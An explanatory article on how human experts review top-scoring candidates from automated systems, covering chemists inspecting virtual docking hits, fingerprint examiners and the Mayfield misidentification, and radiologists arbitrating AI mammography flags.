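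The team also simulated the problem, drawing ordinary molecules' scores from a normal distribution and artifacts' scores from a separate one. They tried two distributions for the artifacts, and with both, artifacts took over the top ranks as the library grew. For the largest libraries, picking 20 molecules from each of five bands covering the top million ranks reduced the share of artifacts among the picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%. This works because artifacts almost disappear below the top 100,000, while the chance that an ordinary molecule will bind changes little over a wide range of high ranks.

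Most false hits are ordinary molecules, not artifacts of this kind, and their scores are somewhat too good because docking is approximate. They occur throughout the ranking, so picking from lower ranks does not avoid them.

A larger library can also give a much higher hit rate. In *Identification of potent high-affinity secondary nucleation inhibitors of Aβ42 aggregation*, researchers searched 539 million molecules for ones that slow the clumping of a protein fragment involved in Alzheimer's disease. Of the molecules they tested, 54% were active. An earlier screen of 1.9 million molecules had found no active molecules.

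### What chemists look for

Nearly all virtual screens include an inspection by eye, according to *Bigger is better in virtual drug screens* (Gloriam, 2019), a commentary on the D4 study. A chemist looks at a picture of the molecule in the pocket, in the position the program predicted. *Multi-Objective Optimization to Improve Structure-Based Virtual Screening at Large Scale* (Skorupan, 2026) names two common warning signs. One is strain, which means that the molecule would have to bend into an unfavourable shape to fit. The other is a polar atom with no hydrogen-bonding partner in the pocket. Such an atom loses the hydrogen bonds it formed with water in solution and gains none to compensate.

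Chemists usually choose a few molecules from many rather than reject a few. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* describes a search of several billion molecules for ones that bind to the D2 dopamine receptor. The researchers grouped the 100,000 best-scoring molecules by similarity, inspected the best molecule of each group, and chose 31 from the 1,000 highest-ranked groups.

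There is little documentation of how far chemists agree with each other about docked molecules. *vSDC*, which presents a method for choosing molecules when few tests are possible, used four docking programs that ranked the same molecules very differently. The researchers inspected the top 1% from each program, or 143 molecules per program. One program's predicted positions looked the most plausible, but the other three programs ranked most of its top molecules poorly. The researchers decided that inspection was too subjective and tested only the molecules that all four programs had placed in their top 1%. There were three such molecules for one protein, one of which was active, and two for another, neither of which was active. Five molecules are too few to show that agreement between programs is a better guide than a chemist's inspection.

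As a group, experts can at least forecast how often docking will succeed. Before the D4 tests, several members of the team graded 440 docked molecules from different parts of the ranking. The team used these grades to predict a hit rate of about 20% at the top of the list, and the measured rate was 24%. However, a chemist could predict the hit rate correctly without knowing which molecules would bind.

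### Chemists' choices compared with the score's

Lyu and colleagues tested that second ability directly. They chose 124 molecules by eye from the 1,000 highest-ranked groups, favouring those that made good and varied contacts with the receptor and passing over strained ones. They also chose 114 from the same ranks by score alone, and 19 molecules were on both lists. They tested both sets in the same way, so the second set shows what they would have found without inspecting the molecules.

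To the researchers' surprise, about 24% of the molecules in each set were hits. With sets of this size, chance could have hidden a true difference of up to about 11 percentage points in either direction, so inspection may have somewhat raised or lowered the hit rate.

The hit rate among the chosen molecules measures skill better here than selectivity does, because the chemists rejected almost nine candidates in ten. If 240 of the 1,000 candidates were active, a perfect chemist choosing 124 would reject all the inactive ones and about half of the active ones. The chemist's selectivity would be only about 2, even though every chosen molecule was active.

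The chemists' hits tended to bind more strongly. Of their 32 hits, 14 (44%) bound to the receptor at concentrations below one micromolar, compared with 7 of the 26 hits (27%) chosen by score alone. The most potent compound in the study, which activates the receptor at 180 picomolar (more than 5,000 times below that threshold), also came from the chemists' list. Gloriam took these results as evidence of the value of human expertise. But with so few molecules, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The advantage is plausible, but confirming it would require a larger test on more than one protein.

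Inspection did not raise the hit rate, possibly because the list contained few gross errors. The very highest-scoring molecules in this screen were hits about as often as those just below them, which would be unlikely if many of the top scores were artifacts. An inspector would have had much more to correct in the sigma-2 list, where almost all of the top 100 molecules had misplaced hydrogens.

We cannot tell from the equal hit rates whether the chemists distrusted the program. They had no competing forecast to defend, and most had worked with this kind of software for years. Rejecting a good molecule also did them very little harm. From the hit rates at different scores, Lyu and colleagues estimated that the library contained about 453,000 molecules that bind to the receptor, with a plausible range of 188,000 to just over a million. A chemist who threw out half the candidates at random would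 still have had plenty to choose from, and the hit rate would have stayed the same. Unnecessary rejections do much more harm in most of the other settings where people review scores.

### Using a second score to find the artifacts

A second scoring program that is built differently may not share the first one's flaws, so it can serve as a check. *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations* advises researchers to rescore docked molecules with an independent method before relying on them. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, tested whether this would catch the artifacts in very large screens. The second method, FACTS, estimates the effect of the surrounding water differently from the first. The two scores were related in a similar way for most molecules that really bind, and the team flagged molecules that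 departed from this pattern.

*Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a post on the specialist blog Practical Fragments, recounts how the researchers first applied the method to molecules with known results. A screen of 1.71 billion molecules against AmpC, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy certain antibiotics, had already led to laboratory tests of more than 1,400 molecules. FACTS flagged 268 of the tested molecules, 262 of which had shown no activity even at a high concentration. In screens against nine proteins, the method flagged between 7% and 19% of the top molecules. It wrongly flagged one strong binder for each of three proteins and none for the other six.

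Wu and colleagues then made a prediction about 128 untested molecules with very high scores against AmpC. FACTS, the second score, flagged 39 of them and passed the other 89. None of the flagged molecules detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 51 (57%) of those that passed did. FACTS had therefore rejected 39 of the 77 inactive molecules and none of the 51 active ones.

This is very good discrimination, but the gain on an ordinary list would be smaller, because the team deliberately made flagged molecules 30% of the 128. If FACTS flagged 7% of a list, and all of those molecules were inactive, removing them would raise the hit rate from roughly 53% to the same 57%. If it flagged 19%, the rate would rise from roughly 46%. The benefit should be largest at the top of a huge library, where artifacts are most common.

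The choice of second method also matters. Practical Fragments reports that the team tried two slower methods on the same problem. GBMV caught at most 24 of the molecules with mistaken high scores and wrongly flagged 9 real binders. The other method, which calculates binding energy by detailed simulation, caught 37 and flagged no real binders.

In *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens*, Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025) used eight methods, ranging from simple formulas and machine learning to quantum mechanics, to rescore the tested molecules from ten successful large screens. The most sophisticated methods usually gave the best predictions, but none of the eight reliably separated binders from inactive molecules across all ten lists. Recalculating the molecules' positions before rescoring helped the physics-based methods slightly but made the simple formulas and machine-learning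 methods worse.

The two studies are compatible because they set different tasks. Wu and colleagues looked for molecules with gross errors, which a second check catches most easily. Sindt and colleagues tested how well each method separated all the binders from all the inactive molecules, and most inactive molecules in such lists are probably false hits with moderate errors. The AmpC test shows the same limit, since 38 of the 89 molecules that FACTS passed were inactive.

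Recent AI programs that predict the structure of a protein and a molecule together have had mixed results on this harder task. Researchers applied two of them to molecules that laboratories had already tested against AmpC, sigma-2 and D4. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen active molecule ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Docking scored between 0.71 and 0.79. The confidence ratings of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Boltz-2, which predicts binding strength directly, did better than docking on sigma-2 (0.84), worse on AmpC (0.68) and about equally well on D4. Docking had some advantage because it had selected most of these molecules.

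### What inspection adds once there is a second score

Software now does part of the inspector's work. Gloriam suggested in 2019 that programmers try to build chemists' criteria into the score, and the docking group's guide, *Filtering and Hit Picking*, now includes a calculation that removes strained molecules. Skorupan tested filters for strain and for polar atoms without partners on many sets of molecules with known activity. The filters clearly improved the ranking for several proteins, but no single cut-off worked for all. Someone still has to decide how much strain is too much for a particular protein, and there may be no test results yet to guide that decision.

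Chemists can also find out why a score is wrong, whereas a second score can flag a molecule without identifying the cause. The researchers in the library-growth study recognised misplaced hydrogens in one screen and strained shapes in another by looking at the top molecules. The causes differ from protein to protein, and the artifacts are too rare to appear in the small trial runs that usually precede a large screen. Once a chemist has recognised a cause, a programmer can correct it for the whole library, which helps far more than rejecting the affected molecules one at a time. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a method that makes such checks easier by docking a library in rounds, so that a chemist can examine after each round why certain molecules scored well.

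It is less clear that chemists can spot the ordinary false hits that a second score lets through. The D4 result suggests they cannot do this well, but that study had no second score. Its 24% hit rate also can't be compared with the 57% for AmpC, because the proteins were different and the AmpC test counted much weaker binding as success. A direct test would let chemists choose from molecules that had passed a second score, and would compare their choices with a random sample from the same list. Laboratories could run this test with existing methods, since the D4 team made and tested 549 molecules for a single study.

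## Fingerprint examiners and the candidates returned by a database search

In a real case, the examiner's decision is often the only evidence of who left a fingerprint, so it can't be checked the way a chemist's choice can, by testing the molecule. Researchers therefore collect prints from known people and test examiners on those.

### From a crime-scene print to a list of candidates

The ridges on a fingertip end or split at points that examiners call minutiae, and the arrangement of these points varies from finger to finger. A print left by accident at a crime scene, called a latent print, is often small, smudged or distorted. The prints on file are usually much clearer because officials took them under controlled conditions.

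To run a search, an examiner typically marks the minutiae on the latent print. The program compares them with every finger in the database, gives each finger a similarity score, and lists the 10 or 20 highest. A high score is mistaken if it belongs to somebody who did not leave the print. According to the FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case*, a trained examiner then compares the listed candidates with the latent print. The examiner can conclude that two prints come from the same finger (an identification) or from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the comparison is inconclusive.

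Examiners also consider the overall ridge flow and sometimes very fine details, but like the program, they rely heavily on minutiae. A candidate whose minutiae misled the program is therefore likely to look convincing to the examiner too, so the examiner's errors are not independent of the program's. The examiner's main advantage is that they can notice a clear detail in one print that is missing from the other and consider whether smudging or pressure could explain it.

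### Why larger databases return more look-alikes

Examiners call a print a close non-match if it comes from a different person but resembles the latent print enough to mislead them. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2023), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, expect such prints to become more common because search programs look for the most similar prints and databases keep growing. According to the *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, instructions for participants in an FBI study, the FBI's database grew from about 58 million people's prints in 2009 to 128 million people's in 2021.

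If one finger in a billion resembled a particular latent print closely enough to mislead an examiner, the database would have had about a 44% chance of containing at least one such finger in 2009 and a 72% chance in 2021. As the database grows, the most similar wrong candidate also tends to resemble the latent print more closely, just as the largest error among top scores grows with the number of cases.

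Better search programs find the right person more often. Innovatrics (2026), a company that makes such software, reports that its program ranked the right person first in 99.3% of searches in a US government test. But if the right person is not on file, a better program will return more convincing look-alikes. Research on face searches found this effect. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes a study by Clothier and colleagues in which lists from more accurate programs led examiners to make more mistakes, whether or not the right person was on the list.

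In everyday work, the right person is often missing from the list of candidates returned by a database search. CSAFE (2025), a forensic research centre at Iowa State University, reports on blind proficiency tests, in which examiners handle test prints without knowing they are tests. The right person was among the top ten candidates 41.7% of the time, below the 53.4% expected from the quality of the prints.

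The gap between the top two scores can help show whether the top candidate is a true match. Tom, Knorr and Davis (2022), in *Next Generation Identification system*, describe trials of the FBI's current program. When the top candidate scored at least 1,200 points above the next one, the top candidate was the right person in 99.3% of trials.

### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a latent print on a plastic bag of detonators and sent the FBI an image of it. The FBI wrongly matched it to Brandon Mayfield. The US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, investigated the error and set out its causes in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

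The report's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* describes how Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, searched a system that held the prints of more than 47 million people. On a list of 20 candidates from the criminal file, Green judged the one with the fourth-highest score to be a match and, following normal practice, stopped comparing candidates. The list gave no names, and Green then looked up the record and found that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager.

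Green showed the two prints to a unit chief, Michael Wieners, who thought the match looked good. Wieners then asked John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience, to verify the identification, and Massey confirmed it.

The upper left part of the latent print had clear details that did not fit Mayfield's finger. Green attributed that part to a separate touch. Wieners accepted this, though he later told investigators that the area had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Two other examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One decided that the comparison was too difficult to finish in the time available. The other did not believe there had been a separate touch, but may have mentioned these doubts to Green only in passing.

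On 13 April the Spanish police sent the FBI a negative report on the match, but the FBI laboratory did not re-examine the print. FBI agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left custody the next day. The FBI withdrew the identification and apologised.

The Inspector General found six main causes. The first was that the two men's prints were unusually similar. The second was circular reasoning, in which the examiners reinterpreted unclear parts of the latent print to fit Mayfield's print after seeing it. Some of the features they counted as agreeing do not exist in Daoud's finger. They also relied on extremely small details that could not support the match, explained differences away, and paid too little attention to the poor quality of the similarities. The last cause was the failure to re-examine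 the match after the Spanish report.

The Inspector General concluded that excessive faith in the search technology had not contributed to the error. Three candidates had higher scores than Mayfield, so Green did not simply accept the program's top-scoring candidate, and automation bias is a poor explanation for the mistake. The search contributed mainly by finding, among tens of millions of people, one whose finger could mislead experienced examiners. For this reason, the Inspector General called for particular care with candidates from database searches, in a passage summarised by Forensic Resources.

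### How often examiners identify the wrong person

An FBI committee that reviewed the Mayfield error called for research into how often examiners make such mistakes. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. The pool included 224 pairs from different people, which the researchers had based on difficult comparisons from searches of the FBI's database. Examiners made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs, and 85% of examiners made at least one such error.

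The FBI and the research organisation Noblis ran a similar study after the FBI had introduced a more accurate search program and its database had more than doubled in size. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), 156 examiners identified the wrong person in 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs. One examiner made most of these errors. The researchers found no evidence that the larger database had raised this error rate.

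These examiners discriminate very well. If we count every response except an identification as a rejection, they rejected 99.8% of the spurious candidates and about 37% of the true ones, including prints they considered too poor to compare. This gives a d′ of about 3.2, roughly twice that of reviewer A in the earlier example. The examiners also set a cautious threshold. Ulery and colleagues note that examiners regard a false identification as a more serious error than a missed one, which is a reason for caution unrelated to distrust of the program.

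Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, found far higher error rates. Examiners from 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies took a mandatory online test that included two close non-matches, pairs in which they saw eight points of agreement followed by one of disagreement. On one pair, 17 of 107 responses (15.9%) were false identifications, and on the other, 27 of 96 (28.1%) were. Written comments suggest that many of those who erred noticed no important difference. Others saw differences but dismissed them as unimportant flaws in the print, much as the FBI's examiners had done.

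Eldridge and colleagues searched several databases for close non-matches, which are similar-looking prints from different sources. They selected 18 pairs and cropped the images to remove obvious differences. Between 40 and 47 examiners judged each pair, and they had to choose between "same source" and "different sources". The examiners knew that the study was about close non-matches, and they made very few false identifications.

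| Study | Non-matching pairs | Participants | Conditions | False identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues | 224, based on hard comparisons from searches of 58 million people | 169 examiners, mostly volunteers | Anonymous; could answer "inconclusive" | 0.1% |
| Hicklin and colleagues | 151, from searches of 128 million people | 156 examiners from US agencies | Anonymous; could answer "inconclusive" | 0.2% |
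| Koehler and Liu | 2 close non-matches | Examiners from 125 Chinese agencies | Mandatory; instructions discouraged "inconclusive" | 15.9% and 28.1% |
| Eldridge and colleagues | 18 close non-matches, cropped | 40 to 47 examiners per pair | Forewarned; could not answer "inconclusive" | Very few |

The choice of pairs probably explains most of the difference between the Chinese and FBI results. Eldridge and colleagues note that two earlier studies had used the pair with the 15.9% error rate. In those studies, 11 of 124 examiners (about 9%) and 3 of 29 (about 10%) made a false identification. The three rates may differ only by chance, but all are far above 0.1%. Different groups of examiners, working under different conditions, were therefore misled by the same pair.

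An average error rate over many pairs can hide one pair that misleads many examiners. If one of the 224 pairs in the 2011 study had misled 22% of examiners, it would have added only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. But we can tell that the study contained no such pair. About 18 examiners compared each non-matching pair, so a pair that deceptive should have produced about four errors, and no pair produced more than one. The 2025 study had about 75 responses per non-matching pair, so such a pair should have produced about 16 errors, but again no two examiners made the same false identification.

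The studies are compatible. Examiners reject almost all of the difficult candidates that a search usually returns, but a few exceptional look-alikes can mislead at least one examiner in ten. The studies do not establish how often such look-alikes turn up in real cases, which is the main uncertainty about the risk of another error like the one in the Mayfield case.

Test conditions also affect error rates. In the 2025 study, 12.9% of responses to non-matching pairs were "inconclusive", and some of these might have been false identifications if the instructions had discouraged that answer, as they did in China. Eldridge and colleagues caution that participants in their study were probably on their guard, and that the selected pairs were not necessarily the closest available. Forewarning may therefore have reduced false identifications in that study. A warning could also make examiners reject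 more true matches, in which case it would change their threshold for declaring a match rather than their skill.

Even a low error rate can matter when most candidates are wrong. Suppose each list has 20 candidates and one list in five includes the right person, so one candidate in 100 is a true match. At the rates in the 2025 study, 10,000 comparisons would produce about 63 correct identifications and 20 false ones. The positive predictive value, or the share of identifications that are correct, would be only about 76% before any verification. The true figure is probably higher, because candidates further down a list usually look less similar than the pairs in the study. It would also be higher without the one participant who made most of the errors.

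### Moving candidates up and down the list

A candidate's rank might also influence the examiner. Dror and Wertheim tested this in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011) by secretly adding altered search results to the ordinary work of 23 examiners. For each of 160 latent prints, they made five versions of the candidate list, with the matching print first, near the top, near the bottom, last or absent. Different examiners received different versions, and each had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, which produced 55,200 comparisons.

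Examiners missed the matching print about 27% of the time. Its position in the candidate list had no clear overall effect on this rate, and they missed it in 26% of cases both when it was first and when it was last. However, they spent more time on the matching print when it was first than when the same print was lower down, and short comparisons were more likely to end in an error.

The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of candidates in the first two positions. In 37 of these cases the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, which cannot be correct and may have been a clicking error. The other 12 were still concentrated near the top. Some examiners chose a wrong candidate near the top even though the right one was further down the list.

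Dror and Wertheim conclude that rank biased the examiners towards the wrong candidates at the top of the list, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about time. They varied the matching print's position at random, whereas the program placed the wrong candidates at the top because it found them most similar. Examiners who didn't know the ranking would probably also have made most of their false identifications among these candidates. Dror and Wertheim reply that similarity alone would not produce such errors on lists that also contained the true match. But a good look-alike can mislead an examiner before they reach the right print, or they can fail to recognise the right print because it is a poor impression.

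In later experiments, the same researchers shuffled some of the lists to separate the effect of rank from that of similarity. In one, which used new prints, examiners missed more true matches on shuffled lists than on lists in the program's order. In the next, shuffling had no clear effect on misses. Rank therefore seems to influence how examiners divide their attention, but its effect on their final decisions is uncertain.

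Using the rank may be reasonable, since a true match is more likely to be at the top, and Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that spending the most time there may be efficient. But an examiner who more readily accepts a candidate because of its rank is no longer checking the program independently. A court that hears both that the program ranked someone first and that an examiner confirmed the match may then count the same evidence twice.

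### Verification as a second look

In the 2011 and 2025 studies, no two examiners made the same false identification. Ulery and colleagues infer that routine blind verification would have caught every false identification in their study. In blind verification, a second examiner compares the prints without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. They add that hiding the conclusion is not enough if laboratories verify only identifications, because the second examiner can then infer it from the request. Verifiers need to receive a mixture of identifications, exclusions and inconclusive results.

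Massey's verification in the Mayfield case was not blind. FBI policy required a second examiner to verify every identification, so Massey knew from the request that Green had made one. A verifier who knows the first examiner's conclusion can repeat the reasoning behind it, including any explanation for awkward differences between the prints. This kind of verification should still catch simple slips, such as clicking the wrong button, but it should not count as an independent second look.

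People who know the result can still see a problem with it. The two examiners who looked at the Mayfield prints informally both noticed differences, and one knew that Green was proud of the identification. But neither was the official verifier or made a formal objection. A blind procedure would have required a second examiner to record a conclusion before learning Green's.

Independent examination works best against errors that only one examiner makes. In a follow-up study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications, and most of the decisions they changed became inconclusive. Four examiners were retested on a pair they had falsely identified before, and none of them repeated the error.

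A second examiner who checks a close non-match sees the same similarity that misled the first. In Koehler and Liu's test, 28.1% of examiners misidentified one such pair. At that rate, an independent verifier would agree with a false identification about 28% of the time, so blind verification would catch roughly seven in ten of these errors. Examiners can also repeat each other's missed matches, because some true matches look wrong to many people. If examiners' wrong exclusions were unrelated, two examiners would both exclude the same matching pair about 0.56% of the time, but Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85% from their 2011 data.

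Evidence from outside the print can reveal an error that two examiners share. By the evening of 19 March, when FBI agents had just begun to watch Mayfield, they had found no evidence that he had recently travelled abroad. This was a reason to check the match again, though it did not prove the match wrong, and neither the search program nor the examiners had taken it into account.

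## Radiologists reviewing mammograms flagged by AI

A breast cancer missed at screening is usually discovered later, because it grows until it causes symptoms or another screening finds it. Researchers can therefore wait a few years and find out which cases the reviewers were wrong to dismiss. A false fingerprint identification, by contrast, may never be discovered.

### From mammogram to recall

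Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two years in Sweden and every three in Britain. In many countries two specialists read each woman's images, which is called double reading. If either flags the exam as suspicious, a small group of readers usually reviews it and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. Swedish radiologists call this review a consensus discussion, and British ones call it arbitration.

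Reading and arbitration rules differ between screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes five British services. Three arbitrated only when the two readers disagreed, and two arbitrated every case that either reader had flagged. In four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, so the second reading was not blind in the sense used in fingerprint verification.

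Most flags are false alarms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a German programme in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. For every 1,000 women, radiologists discussed the exams of about 118 in a consensus discussion, recalled 42 of those women and found cancer in 6.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next routine screening. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the radiologist Kristina Lång explains that researchers judge a screening method by the rate of these cancers because deaths take too long to count. Interval cancers are also the main evidence that reviewers have wrongly dismissed flagged mammograms, since women with a clear result do not normally have further tests.

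An AI program can join the two human readers or replace one of them. It computes a suspicion score from the images, marks suspicious areas, and flags the exam if the score passes a threshold. A high score is mistaken if it triggers a flag and the woman has no cancer.

### Flags from the AI and flags from colleagues

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. The 5,489 exams flagged by at least one of the three went to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared the decisions reached in these discussions according to which of the three had flagged the exam.

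| Who flagged the exam | Exams | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flagged exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28.3 |

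The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by a radiologist as one flagged only by the AI. Yet the AI-only flags led to twice as many detected cancers from a third as many recalls. The panel also seems to have made little use of the AI's negative readings. It recalled 623 women whose exams the AI had not flagged, and only 18 of them had cancer.

These figures suggest that the panel relied too little on the AI. Among the women it recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. If the panel wanted to find as many cancers as possible with a given number of recalls, it appears to have stopped recalling women with AI-only flags too early. It should have continued until the next one was no more likely to have cancer than the next woman flagged by a radiologist.

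But those percentages are averages over all the women recalled, and the argument depends on the women who came closest to being recalled. The 86 recalled exams may have shown clear signs of cancer and the other 1,800 nothing of concern, in which case the panel was right not to recall more. If the panel had recalled 14.2% of the AI-only group too, it would have recalled 182 more women. At least six of them would have needed to have cancer for these extra recalls to find cancer as often as those based on one radiologist's flag. Nobody knows whether six did, because the panel dismissed their flags. This selective labels problem also affects the cancers per flagged exam, since the 1.0% and 0.5% leave out any cancer among the dismissed women.

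AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a trade-press report on the paper, quotes the researchers' warning that the recall rate may be low because the AI flagged exams whose signs are less obvious to radiologists, not because radiologists mistrust it. The researchers plan to count the interval cancers in each group once enough time has passed.

### What happened to women whose flags arbitrators dismissed

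In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms, mostly from 2016, of 50,000 women at two London screening centres, so they knew who had developed cancer over the following 39 months. They compared the original pair of human readers with a pair made up of the original first reader and an AI system from Google. Under the two centres' own rules, 8,732 cases needed arbitration. In a reader study, 22 specialists working in pairs decided these cases afresh. They saw the AI's marks on the images but not its scores.

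The AI had flagged 3,124 women who did not develop cancer, and the arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 of those flags. They also overruled 93 correct flags on women who had cancer or later developed it. The original readers had found the cancer at that screening in 13 of these women. The other 80 were diagnosed later, 28 with interval cancers (found between screenings) and 52 at the next screening round.

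The paper also reports the share of images in each group on which the AI marked at least one area, which gives an approximate number of flags to compare with these dismissals.

| Women whom the AI flagged | Flags | Overruled by arbitrators |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer during follow-up | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |
| Cancer found at that screening | about 330 | 13 (about 4%) |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 (about 76%) |

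The arbitrators rejected false flags nearly 19 times as often as flags on cancers found at that screening. But they rejected flags on cancers found later about as often as false flags, so on these cases they did no better than if they had rejected three in four flags at random.

The contrast is partly a result of how the cancers are categorized. A cancer counts as found at screening if human readers already saw it in the same images, and as a later cancer if they missed it, so another pair of human readers would naturally do well on the first kind and badly on the second.

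Some of the flags on later cancers were also right only by luck. The AI flagged about 7% of the women who stayed free of cancer, and at that rate it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers even if their images showed no sign of disease. Warren and colleagues checked where the AI had placed its marks in 84 of the 93 overruled cases. In 36 of them, the AI had not marked the cancer. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue in the marked area in one of those cases was right about that area, although sending the woman home was still the wrong outcome. In another 44 cases, the AI had marked the cancer correctly, but in 20 of these it had also marked at least one healthy area. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked only one of them correctly.

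The arbitrators were right in 2,307 of their 2,400 dismissals of AI flags (96%), but the other 93 were missed cancers, which do far more harm than unnecessary recalls. Reversing all 2,400 dismissals would have meant recalling about 26 women for every cancer, and further tests might not have found the smallest cancers at that stage. In the Swedish trial, the panel recalled 29 women flagged by a single radiologist for each cancer it found among them. A programme that accepts such a yield from its radiologists' flags has little reason to refuse it from an AI's, though few programmes could cope with that many extra recalls.

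The arbitrators could often compare a mammogram with the same woman's earlier ones, whereas this AI looked only at the current images. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women whose correct flags they overruled, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated with the AI as second reader. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers sometimes dismissed a flag because the area had not changed since the last screening. Lack of change is usually reassuring, and it probably helped the arbitrators remove many false flags, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged. Information that the AI lacks can therefore lead an expert to override a correct score.

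Before arbitration, the human-and-AI pair had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and the human pair 15%. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. The arbitrators had removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early, and the overall results were about equally good with and without it. Kelly and colleagues had tested the same AI on 115,973 women and estimated that using it as the second reader would increase the number of cancers detected by about 18%, but that estimate was based on the readings before arbitration. Forecasts of an AI's benefits can be much too optimistic if they leave out the people who review its flags.

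### Distrust or signs that are hard to see

In a survey after the London study, most of the arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. That answer may reflect distrust, but it could equally be a fair response to a tool whose flags were mostly wrong. An experiment at a French hospital helps to separate distrust of AI from the difficulty of the task, because some readers did not know whether they were reviewing a person's judgment or a machine's.

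*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each exam first and marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then reviewed the exams with these marks visible, and could accept them, remove them or add their own. AI and human marks looked the same. The study randomized whether the first reader was the AI or a human, and whether the reviewer knew which.

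Counting each breast separately, the reviewers reversed 193 of 394 false positive readings and 13 of 316 correct positive ones, a selectivity of about 12. The odds that a reviewer would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI as if it came from a human. But all 13 cancers that the reviewers dismissed had also been flagged by the AI, not by a human first reader.

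Reviewers rejected the AI's flags more often both when the flags were wrong and when they were right, as we would expect if they distrusted the AI. But in six of the 13 dismissals, the reviewer did not know whether the AI or a person had made the first reading. Some reviewers may have guessed, since the AI often marked harmless calcium deposits, but distrust of machines is unlikely to explain all six. Dembrower and colleagues suggested that their own results arose because the AI flags less obvious signs. That explanation probably applies here too, since most of the 13 cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries.

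Reviewers corrected a first-reading error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the first reader's identity and in 13.6% when they did not. They dismissed almost the same number of true cancers (seven when they knew and six when they did not). All of them had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, so knowing the source may have helped them judge which marks to doubt, which is more useful than distrusting machines in general. But reviewers dismissed only 13 cancers in total, so the study could easily have missed a harmful effect of disclosure.

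The radiologists corrected 63% of the AI's false flags on large calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. A benign mass can look much like a cancer, so the resemblance that led to the AI's error may also mislead the radiologist checking it, as can happen with similar fingerprints.

### Alerts after a normal reading

A programme can ask the radiologist who judged a mammogram normal to look again, instead of sending every flag to a panel. Eisemann and colleagues studied such a system in PRAIM, a project at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists could choose to read exams in software whose AI flagged the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. They first read a flagged exam without the AI's marks. If they judged it normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and they had to accept or reject the alert.

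Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software showed this alert after a normal reading 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so cancer was present in at least 9% of the exams that triggered an alert.

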